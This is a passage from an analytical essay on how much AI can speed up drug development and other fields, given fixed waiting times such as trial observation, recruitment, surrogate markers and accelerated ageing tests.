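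An early marker can replace the wait only for products similar to those used to validate it. Kawaguchi (2026) notes in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence, because SABRE's results come from trials of drugs with other mechanisms. Engineers who heat materials to age them faster face the same limit.

The range seems fairly wide for bone. Most of SABRE's trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, but Vilaca and colleagues found that two drugs that work differently fell on the same line at 24 months. IFP regards fluoride as an exception that animal tests would now catch before any human trial. If so, a quick test of bone strength can identify the drugs for which density is misleading, which is much better than waiting for fractures. But the test depended on understanding why fluoride had failed,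 and that understanding came after the failure.

AI-designed drugs are more likely than others to fall outside the range, partly because they are novel and partly because of how they are selected. Suppose a model generates 10,000 candidates and a company picks those with the greatest predicted effect on bone density. This selects for large values of a and may favour compounds that raise density in an unusual way, as fluoride did. Developers can therefore rely less on a marker's past record as they optimise harder for it.

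An early marker can also miss unexpected harms. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib, one of the two drugs that fell on SABRE's line, raised bone density. BioCentury's *Odanacatib* (2014) reported 47% fewer hip fractures and 54% fewer spinal fractures than on placebo. But 187 of 8,043 women on odanacatib had a stroke, compared with 137 of 8,028 on placebo, and Merck abandoned the drug.

A trial based on bone density would probably have missed the stroke risk. With 250 women in each group and the same long follow-up, about six would have had a stroke on odanacatib and four on placebo, a difference too small to notice. A two-year trial would have had even fewer strokes. Density would have predicted the benefit correctly, but regulators would have had to discover the stroke risk after approval. Smaller and shorter trials thus move some of the waiting from before approval to after it.

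### How good are the simulations?

A simulation could in principle estimate d as well as a and b, because it could include every route by which a drug acts. The most ambitious attempts are virtual cells, models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven neural-network models with deliberately simple formulas in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, and found that none of the seven did better. Over 1,200 teams then submitted results to a public contest, and Arc Institute acknowledged in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that such models did not yet consistently outperform simple formulas.

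The dispute isn't settled. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, points to newer measures of accuracy on which the large models do perform better. *VCBench* (2026) notes that how to interpret a score depends on how closely the test cells resemble the training cells, which is the same range problem that surrogates have. The next contest tests this directly by requiring models to predict responses in six cell lines for which they have no perturbation data from training, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Even a model with a perfect score would be far from replacing the wait, because many biological steps separate gene activity in a dish from a leukaemia that appears ten years after treatment.

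Organ-on-chip devices grow living human cells in small channels with fluid flowing past them. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip*, tested liver chips on 27 drugs without telling the laboratory staff which was which. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that damage human livers and none of the safe ones. Such screening could keep many harmful drugs out of trials. But doctors already knew what all 27 drugs did to people, so the study did not test whether the chips can forecast the effects of new drugs.

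Human cells can also behave differently once inside a person. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes the first CAR-T therapies, which used immune cells engineered to attack cancer. The cells killed tumour cells effectively in the laboratory but faded quickly in patients. Trials with fewer than ten patients each, which tracked the cells closely, helped researchers work out that they lacked a second activation signal. Immunologists had known for decades that such cells need one, so an AI that had read the literature might have suggested it earlier. The strength of the improved version's effect still surprised its designers.

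The clearest success in predicting toxicity has been with a harm that appears quickly. In *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction*, Li and colleagues (2019) used a computer model of a human heart cell to rank drugs by their risk of causing a dangerous heart rhythm. They fixed the model before testing it on 16 drugs not used to build it, and it met every accuracy target. The model needs only laboratory measurements of how a drug affects a few electrical currents in the cell. Slow harms such as cancer rarely have such a short and well-understood chain of causes.

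In clinical trials, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular participant would have fared on placebo. A model trained on placebo patients from earlier trials makes the prediction from the participant's data at the start of the trial. If the predictions have a correlation r with the actual outcomes, adjusting for them multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − r², so a trial with r = 0.5 needs about 25% fewer people. In 2022 the EMA accepted one version of this method for trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. The method can shorten recruitment, but every participant still has to complete the full treatment period. A twin also can't predict the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

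Ageing clocks come closest to the marker an optimist would want, because they could in principle replace decades of waiting for deaths. They estimate a person's biological age, usually from chemical tags on DNA. So far, though, different clocks can give different results for the same treatment. In a two-year trial of eating less, Waziry and colleagues (2023) found that one clock showed slower ageing while two others showed no significant change. Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found that omega-3 supplements slowed several clocks by about three months over three years.

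Checking such a small effect against survival would be very hard. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so being three months younger should lower the death rate by about 2%, too little for an ordinary trial to detect. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* uses bone density as its example of a valid surrogate, but ageing research has nothing like the set of trials that supports bone density. To validate a clock, researchers would need many trials of treatments that change lifespan noticeably, and they don't yet have such treatments.

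### Can old records supply the missing years?

Optimists have a good reply to the circularity, which is that much of the waiting has already happened. Companies, hospitals and universities hold decades of trial results, medical records and stored blood samples. An AI system could search the results and records for early signs of later outcomes, and laboratories could measure new markers in the old samples. SABRE is evidence that this works, since it validated a marker using only finished trials.

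For common diseases with many completed trials, this reply seems largely right. But the amount of evidence depends on the number of trials, not the number of patients, and AI can't add to the number of past trials. The 14 trials in SABRE's main analysis of spinal fractures included about 70,000 people but provided only 14 data points, which is why the confidence interval for R² is so wide, from 0.33 to 0.84.

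AI can increase the number of candidate markers, but with more candidates, more will look strong by chance. IFP gives 0.65 as a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. With 14 equally weighted trials, a marker unrelated to the outcome has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching that value, so a search through 100,000 candidates would turn up about 50 useless markers that look strong. Researchers could weed these out by testing them on trials left out of the search, but with so few trials, they could leave out very few.

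Ordinary medical records are far more plentiful, but they mostly help to estimate b. A randomised trial found that hormone replacement therapy combining oestrogen and progestin increased heart problems. Doctors had expected hormone replacement therapy to protect women's hearts, partly because it lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. More records linking low cholesterol to less heart disease would only have made this mistaken argument look stronger.

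Gene therapies as new as Skysona have little past data to search. AI may be most useful at the start, by helping researchers decide which samples and measurements to collect from the first patients. When late harms appear, researchers can then check that material for early signs.

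## How far can AI shorten the development of a drug?

Patients usually take a new drug for the first time more than five years after the project began. Researchers start from a target, typically a protein involved in the disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. Paul and colleagues (2010) modeled pharmaceutical research and estimated how long a typical project spends on each early stage. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average durations of the trials and the regulatory review for 2011 to 2020.

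| Stage | Typical duration | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| From target to first active compounds | 1.0 year | Computation, laboratory screening |
| From active compounds to promising ones | 1.5 years | Making and testing variants |
| Optimising the best compounds | 2.0 years | Repeated rounds of design and laboratory tests |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 year | Animal studies, manufacturing, paperwork |
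| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Paperwork, recruitment, observation, idle time |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | The same |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | The same |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Paperwork, analysis, decision |

These stages add up to 16 years. The figures for phases 1 and 2 are higher than those in the FDA's guide, where phase 1 lasts several months and phase 2 at most two years. The higher figures probably measure the time from the start of one phase to the start of the next, which would include months when no trial is under way.

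### What fills nine years of trials

The three phases take 9.2 years, but observing patients may take up only about one of those years. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told reporters in April 2026 that 45% of the time between the start of phase 1 and the application for approval is "dead time" that staff spend on paperwork, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. That would be 4.1 of the 9.2 years.

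Recruitment takes about as long. Enrolling patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to an article by an executive of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers (*Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Enrolment for three trials in a row would therefore take another 4.1 years. That leaves about a year for observing patients after the last one has joined. This split is rough because the figures come from different sources and years.

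Some of the dead time falls between trials, while companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* puts these gaps at a total of 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. Its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. If the gaps now total about 20 months, Makary's figure implies another two and a half years of paperwork within the trials.

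That is plausible, because each hospital or clinic has to approve the study and sign a contract before it can enrol anyone. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* examined nine large trials of heart treatments that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days to start up, while the fastest tenth took 106. The slower sites faced much the same rules, so a good part of the five-month difference was probably avoidable.

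So far, clinical development as a whole isn't getting faster. It took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, matching its previous peak in 2022.

### Two drugs with different limits

How much AI can help depends on how long the decisive trial has to follow its patients. Doctors can judge the effect of a psoriasis pill after 16 weeks, but a trial of an osteoporosis drug may have to run for three to five years (the table assumes four) before patients have had enough fractures to compare the groups. The table also assumes that the 5.5 years before phase 1 consist of 1.5 years of desk work, 3.5 years of laboratory work and half a year of animal studies that can't go any faster.

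| Kind of time | Psoriasis pill | Osteoporosis drug |
|---|---|---|
| Desk work, paperwork and idle time | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Laboratory work | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Recruitment | 4.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Fixed part of animal studies | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Observing patients | 1.0 year | 4.5 years |
| Total | 16.0 years | 19.5 years |

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current general-purpose AI could make desk work and laboratory work about twice as fast. If recruitment stays as slow as it is now, the fixed fraction f for the psoriasis pill is (4.1 + 0.5 + 1.0)/16, or 0.35. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(0.35 + 0.65/2), which is about 1.5. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI could make desk work up to 100 times as fast and laboratory work up to 25 times as fast. The next table divides each kind of time by its own speed-up.

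| Assumption | Psoriasis pill | Osteoporosis drug |
|---|---|---|
| Desk and laboratory work 2 times faster | 10.8 years (1.5 times faster) | 14.3 years (1.4) |
| Desk work 100 times faster, laboratory work 25 times | 5.8 years (2.8) | 9.3 years (2.1) |
| The same, with recruitment 4 times faster | 2.7 years (5.9) | 6.2 years (3.1) |
| All work and recruitment instantaneous | 1.5 years (10.7) | 5.0 years (3.9) |

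Once the desk work is fast, recruitment is the largest remaining delay for the psoriasis pill, and observation is the largest for the osteoporosis drug. Accepting bone density after two years as the trial's endpoint, instead of fractures, would cut the last figure for osteoporosis from five years to three.

The second row is already very generous, since it assumes that the FDA would review an application in five days and that hospital lawyers would speed up just as much. Hebenstreit and colleagues took their numbers from 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications, mostly in computational tasks and automated laboratory experiments. These speed-ups fell into two clusters, one below threefold and the other above tenfold for physical work or above fiftyfold for cognitive work. Their estimates for future AI are based on the higher cluster.

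The eight senior researchers consulted had led projects that took six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought a hundredfold acceleration of experiment design was too optimistic, and seven of eight thought the same about generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in administration, and four of seven found the estimate for ethics approval plausible. Such gains would matter a good deal in drug development because paperwork and idle time take up so much of the total time. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

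Recruitment could also slow down if AI produces many good drug candidates, because testing them would require many more trials than the 5,318 that drug companies started in 2024. If the number of trials doubled while the number of willing patients stayed the same, enrolment would take about twice as long. The psoriasis pill in the second row would then need 9.9 years instead of 5.8. Software that matches patients' records to trials could find more volunteers, though there may be few left to find for a rare disease.

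### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the clearest test so far. The disease scars the lungs for no known reason. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, the company reported going from discovery to a preclinical candidate in 18 months, compared with the usual five to six years or more.

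The trial results are promising but early. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Insilico divided the patients among placebo and several doses, so each group was small and chance could have had a large effect on the difference. The first patient in a phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. That trial will treat about 320 people for a year at 47 centres in China, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

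That trial will take about twice as long as rentosertib's discovery did. Treatment takes one year of the 37 months, leaving about two years for enrolment and analysis. Each centre will recruit about seven patients, which works out to one every three to four months if enrolment takes most of those two years. Designing the drug faster would not shorten enrolment.

GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI, faces a similar wait. Its two phase 3 trials each need 786 people. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028. The main results are due about six to twelve months after that, so enrolling the patients should take much longer than monitoring the last of them.

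Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. According to Dermatology Times, it blocks TYK2, a protein in an inflammatory pathway that drives the disease. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. As of mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug.

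Approval of zasocitinib might not change that, because people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. The drug still shows how quickly development can go when 16 weeks are enough to judge the effect. Only about seven years will have passed between the compound's identification and the FDA's decision.

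Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, but the drug didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Better predictions about cells or molecules don't help much if researchers have misunderstood what drives the disease in people.

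The success rates so far fit this explanation. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled drugs with others from small companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1, substantially more than the others, but their phase 2 success rate was about the same. Too few had finished phase 3 to compare. Success in phase 1 depends heavily on the molecule, while success in phase 2 depends more on whether acting on the target helps patients. Most of the companies used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so there was less reason to expect an improvement in phase 2.

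The phase 1 advantage is also uncertain. According to the FDA's guide, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, which is close to the 75% for AI-enabled drugs, whereas Paul and colleagues assumed only 54%. Roland describes the group of AI-enabled drugs as relatively small. If it contained 40 drugs and 30 passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 60% to 86%.

If the improvement is real, and phase 1 success rises from 54% to 75% while later success rates stay the same, companies in Paul and colleagues' model would need to put 6.2 drugs into phase 1 for every one they launch, down from 8.6. That would save a lot of money and spare many patients a useless treatment, but it wouldn't shorten the trials of the drug that succeeds.

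### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Dario Amodei argued in a 2026 interview that trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs, and might take one year. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo, who quotes the exchange, replies that Amodei conflates a trial's success rate with its speed. Developers who were confident that a drug works would still have to recruit, say, a thousand patients and wait for the illness to progress.

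Osteoporosis is her main example. Researchers can remove a rat's ovaries to reproduce the bone loss that follows menopause, and the rat's response to a drug predicts the human response well. As a result, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. But the trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

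Amodei's argument is stronger when applied to a disease rather than a single drug. If companies try one idea at a time and each has a 10% chance of working, they will need ten attempts on average to find one that works. If each has a 50% chance, they will need two. Patients would then get an effective drug much sooner, even if every trial took as long as before. In practice, companies test many ideas at once, which reduces the time saved.

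There is also a direct link between how well a drug works and how long its trial must last, because large effects are easier to detect. Statisticians measure an effect on events such as deaths or fractures with the hazard ratio, HR, which is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. In a trial with two equal groups, the number of events needed is roughly

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

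The figures 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and a 10% risk of missing a real effect. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a hip fracture each year.

| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | People needed for a three-year trial | Time needed with 13,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 330 | 13,000 | 3 years |
| 50% | 87 | 3,900 | 11 months |
| 70% | 29 | 1,500 | 4 months |

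The first row falls within the range of real osteoporosis trials. A drug that prevented 70% of fractures would need only about a ninth as many person-years of observation. So if AI makes drugs more powerful as well as more likely to work, Teslo's two variables are less separate than she suggests. A company that could predict the effect accurately could also plan a smaller trial from the start.

This may already be happening in deadly cancers, although AI is not the reason. *Tarlatamab Plus Durvalumab Cuts Risk of Death by 58%* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a trial of 563 people with advanced small cell lung cancer. Median survival was 21.1 months with both drugs and 12.7 months with durvalumab alone. The hazard ratio was 0.42, low enough to pass the threshold for success at an interim analysis. By the formula, 56 deaths would be enough to detect an effect this large. With all 563 patients enrolled,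 that many would die in under three months at the rates these figures imply. Recruiting the patients is then likely to take longer than observing them.

For slow diseases, though, the four months in the table are unrealistic. The calculation assumes that the drug works fully from the first dose, but new bone takes time to form. If a disease worsens slowly, even a drug that stops it completely will look little better than placebo at first, because the placebo group hasn't had time to decline. In the rentosertib trial, patients on placebo lost only 20 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks. A drug that just halted the disease would have produced a difference of that size, which would have been very hard to detect among 71 people. Rentosertib's apparent effect was about six times larger because lung capacity rose rather than holding steady.

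Harms are just as hard to find when a drug has a large benefit. A trial of 1,500 people would probably have missed the extra strokes among women taking odanacatib, even though the drug roughly halved fractures. Keeping all 13,000 people but stopping after four months would be no better for finding slow harms, since nobody would have taken the drug for longer. The existing standard for drugs meant for long-term use requires about 100 people to take the drug for a year before approval. A one-year programme could meet that standard only if those patients started almost at once.

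One year seems achievable for a single trial if the drug has a strong, quick effect and recruitment is fast. This is much less likely for drugs that target osteoporosis or ageing, unless an early marker can replace the long-term outcome.

Teslo also points out that slow trials influence which drugs companies try to develop. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes everything except observation cheaper, companies may move even further towards diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly.

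She thinks better drugs depend on faster trials. Most AI systems in this field learn from cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. Small early trials could supply the missing human data, but a model can learn from them only as fast as companies run them. Her preferred reform is the Australian system, in which an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

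### FDA's attempt to remove the dead time

In April 2026 the FDA announced a programme of real-time clinical trials. Normally, hospitals send trial data to the company developing the drug, which analyses the data and later submits the results to the regulator. In the new trials, the FDA receives signals about safety and effectiveness while they are running. If regulators already know the results when one phase ends, the company might be able to start the next one with little or no gap.

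Two companies took part at first. AstraZeneca was running a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and the FDA had already received and checked signals from the trial. Amgen was still choosing sites for an early trial of tarlatamab in a less advanced stage of small cell lung cancer. The FDA also planned a larger pilot and intended to choose its participants in August.

Jeremy Walsh, FDA's chief AI officer, told reporters that the approach might cut overall trial time by 20% to 40%, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. That would be 1.8 to 3.7 of the 9.2 years that the three phases take. Removing every gap between trials would save about 1.7 years, slightly less than his lowest figure. Reaching 40% would also require eliminating nearly all the paperwork within trials, including hospital contracts, which faster reporting to FDA doesn't speed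 up.

As of 3 November 2026, the programme had shown that data can reach FDA in real time, but not that development gets shorter, according to Schell in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics had asked FDA to clarify the pilot's objectives and set specific measures of success. Without a comparison group or at least a clear baseline, it will be hard to tell whether the programme shortened a trial.

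Some of the time between phases is also useful. A company needs time to decide whether the results justify exposing more people to the drug, and regulators who watch a trial continuously may react to chance patterns. Stephanie Morain and Fred Ledley, two outside experts interviewed by Fierce Biotech, supported cutting administrative delays but worried that speed could conflict with the quality of review. For now, the FDA will look only at measures agreed in advance and will still collect the data in the usual way, which should limit the risk.

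FDA will also test faster ways to begin phase 1, the first trials in people, in a pilot it described in September (FDA 2026). Makary has since left, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Like the real-time programme, the pilot addresses institutional delays, so it could save time with or without better AI.

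### What the COVID-19 vaccines reveal about institutional delay

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move much faster. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* covers ten years of medicines registered in Europe. The median medicine spent 7.3 years in clinical development, while the Pfizer-BioNTech and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, neither of which AI designed, took eight months, or about 11 times less.

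Institutions must account for less than 91% of the usual time, which would be their share if they had caused the entire difference. The median covers many kinds of medicine, and some of the long delays had technical causes. The slowest drug, an antibiotic called oritavancin, took more than 18 years, partly because its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times. The two vaccines were also the fastest cases in the study, and few drugs will receive as much money and attention.

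Governments and companies still removed a lot of waiting. Companies overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. Regulators reviewed data as it came in. Because volunteers were plentiful, recruitment took only months, compared with about four years in the typical timeline above.

The pandemic shortened the time needed to see whether the COVID-19 vaccine worked. In Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial of about 43,500 people, 162 people on placebo and eight on the vaccine caught COVID-19 (Polack et al., 2020). Those 170 cases accumulated in less than four months because the virus was spreading widely. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same number of people would have needed ten times as long to produce as many cases.

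With a vaccine this effective, a dozen cases would have been enough to show that it worked. Safety took longer to assess, and the FDA wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose. That was long enough to catch most common reactions, but not harms that take longer to appear.

The vaccines also show that the fixed times in the psoriasis example could be shorter. That example allows one year for observing patients across three separate trials, but the vaccine developers completed all their clinical work in eight months by partly overlapping the trial phases. Makers of other fast-acting drugs could do the same if they were willing to expose more people before the earlier results were complete. Overlap would also save some time for an osteoporosis drug, but its developers would still have to wait about four years for fractures to occur.

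## Which other fields can AI speed up, and which are tied to the calendar?

A psoriasis pill shows its effect in 16 weeks, while an osteoporosis trial may need four years to collect enough fractures. Other fields also differ in how long results take, and three questions give a rough comparison. How long is the shortest test that would reveal a failure? Can people run the test in parallel or speed it up physically? Does the outcome that matters appear only late?

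### Mathematics and software

Once a mathematical proof is written, the only delay is the time needed to check it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in August 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems, and that the computing needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's rates. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result for a computer to check.

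On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error undermined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

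*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the 722 manuscripts, but not all, had Lean proofs. The collection's maintainers warn that some results without Lean proofs could have problems. Checking those results depends on human readers, or on someone writing a Lean proof later. One day is still a very short feedback delay, but we can't infer from the three withdrawals how many errors remain, because nobody could have read the whole collection in that time.

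Writing a Lean proof can take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result, while the Lean version had to prove that result from first principles because Lean's library didn't yet include it. This kind of delay can shrink, because once someone adds the result to the library, later proofs can use it.

Duraisamy guesses that thinking and routine mathematical work make up about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics. If so, even infinitely fast AI would make the field only ten times faster, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The limit is surely much higher for finding and checking proofs alone, so the remaining 10% would have to consist of other things, such as mathematicians coming to understand the results.

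Software also gives quick feedback, since a programmer can run thousands of tests in minutes. But tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. A security flaw called Shellshock entered Bash, a program that runs typed commands on many computers, in 1989, and the public learned of it in 2014. An attacker could have used the flaw from the start, so the 25-year delay arose because nobody had checked for it, not because its effects took time to appear. AI systems that read code can greatly shorten delays of this kind.

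Other software faults normally appear only after the software has run for a long time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 left powered on for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter in the generator software would overflow. If a counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it reaches 2^31 after 248.6 days. An engineer can find such a fault without waiting eight months by starting the counter just below its limit, which produces the failure within seconds.

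That method works only for conditions that engineers can reproduce. After release, software also runs on new hardware and alongside unusual combinations of other programs, and attackers try new methods against it, so people will miss some faults however well they test beforehand.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much these laboratories speed up materials research. Its measure was the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a target divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6. Most comparisons were with random choices, and most reused data from finished experiments. The advantage over an experienced chemist, who doesn't choose at random, is probably smaller.

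The factor also counts experiments, not calendar time. Suppose each experiment takes eight hours, and an algorithm finds a good material after 60 experiments while random choice needs 360. If the algorithm waits for each result before choosing the next experiment, it takes 20 days. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 360 random experiments at once and finish in eight hours. An algorithm that chooses experiments in batches gets part of the saving in experiments and part of the saving in time.

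*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory that took two hours to test, in parallel, 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents also set up their laboratory. Given photographs of the room and a scientific goal, they built a simulated copy of the laboratory, wrote the control programs and worked out how the robot arm should move a plate between instruments. Reasoning about every movement was too slow for the chemistry, so the agents saved successful sequences as scripts that could run without them.

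The robots then prepared quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a plate with 96 wells. They tested 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients, each in two wells. The 48 reactions would have taken 16 days if run one after another, but they took eight hours in parallel. The agents' planning could not shorten those eight hours, and the brightest well was still getting brighter at the last measurement.

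Short experiments like these show whether a material works today, but a catalyst that performs well for two hours may still wear out within a year. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to a commercial product. The paper predicts that self-driving laboratories will shorten this drastically, which seems right for the discovery stage. Durability testing is harder to speed up because it requires aging the material.

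### Speeding up ageing with heat

Chip makers want to know whether a chip will last ten years without waiting ten years. Many of the chemical and physical processes that wear out a chip go faster when it is hot, so engineers test it in an oven. The acceleration factor in these tests is the number of hours of normal use that one hour in the oven represents. (It has nothing to do with the factor for self-driving laboratories, despite the name.) The Arrhenius equation gives

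AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins. The activation energy, Ea, measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and assumes that chips normally run at 55 °C. For a test at 125 °C, the calculation is

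(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) = 4.35

The exponential of 4.35 is about 77, so the usual 1,000-hour test represents 77,000 hours of use, or 8.8 years. That is a little short of the ten years the company gives.

More heat shortens the test further. Texas Instruments says most modern chips are instead tested for 300 hours at 150 °C, which cuts the test from six weeks to less than two. Analog Devices' factor for that temperature is 258, so 300 hours represent 77,400 hours of use, almost the same as in the six-week test. Heat also shortens humidity tests. In JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, an industry standard, 96 hours at 130 °C replace at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C if the part absorbs all the moisture it can hold within a day.

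### When heat gives the wrong answer

These calculations are accurate only if the assumed activation energy is right. If a chip has a second weakness with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the acceleration factor for that weakness at 125 °C is only about 6.5, and 1,000 hours of testing represent nine months of use. The chip could therefore pass the test and fail in its second year.

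Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, engineers varied the temperature and the current. At 130 °C and the higher current, the diodes began to fail in a new way. With those results included, the formula predicted physically impossible lifetimes at room temperature, so the engineers had to exclude the results.

R. A. Evans, an expert on reliability, wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". Chip makers have a better case for a factor of 77 than most manufacturers would, because they have sold enormous numbers of chips and can compare their predictions with the failures customers report. The first makers of a new kind of device don't have those reports to check their predictions against.

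Batteries tolerate less heat than chips, and they age in at least two ways, from storage and from use. *SAGE* (2026), a battery simulator, assumes activation energies of 53 kilojoules per mole for storage and 35 for use. With the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, in place of k, raising the temperature from 25 °C to 55 °C makes storage ageing 7.1 times faster but increases the damage from each charge only 3.6 times. Two months at 55 °C would therefore correspond to 14 months of storage but only about seven months of use at the same rate of charging. The test has no single acceleration factor, and the right mix of storage and charging depends on whether the battery is for a taxi or for a car that is usually parked.

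*Theory of SEI Formation in Rechargeable Batteries* (2012) used six months of measurements under milder heating, at 30 to 60 °C, to predict how a battery would age over 14.5 months at 15 °C. The prediction was reasonably good, and the test was 2.4 times faster than waiting the full 14.5 months.

Predicting battery life from early behaviour has worked better than using heat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, predicted how many charging cycles 123 large battery cells would last before losing a tenth of their capacity. They estimated that ordinary testing would take 1,333 days and their method 33, because it needs only the first 50 cycles from about half of the cells. Its average error was 7.2%. The method had learned only from small cylindrical cells, but it also worked on the test cells, which were large and flat and included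 newer electrode materials.

All of these were lithium-ion cells, though, and the test drew on results that a manufacturer had gathered over five years. A battery with an entirely different chemistry might need years of new measurements before anyone could trust such a forecast. Average life is also not the only outcome that matters. If a flaw makes one cell in a million catch fire, then by the rule of three, engineers would have to test about three million cells to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

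### Chip factories and reactor steel

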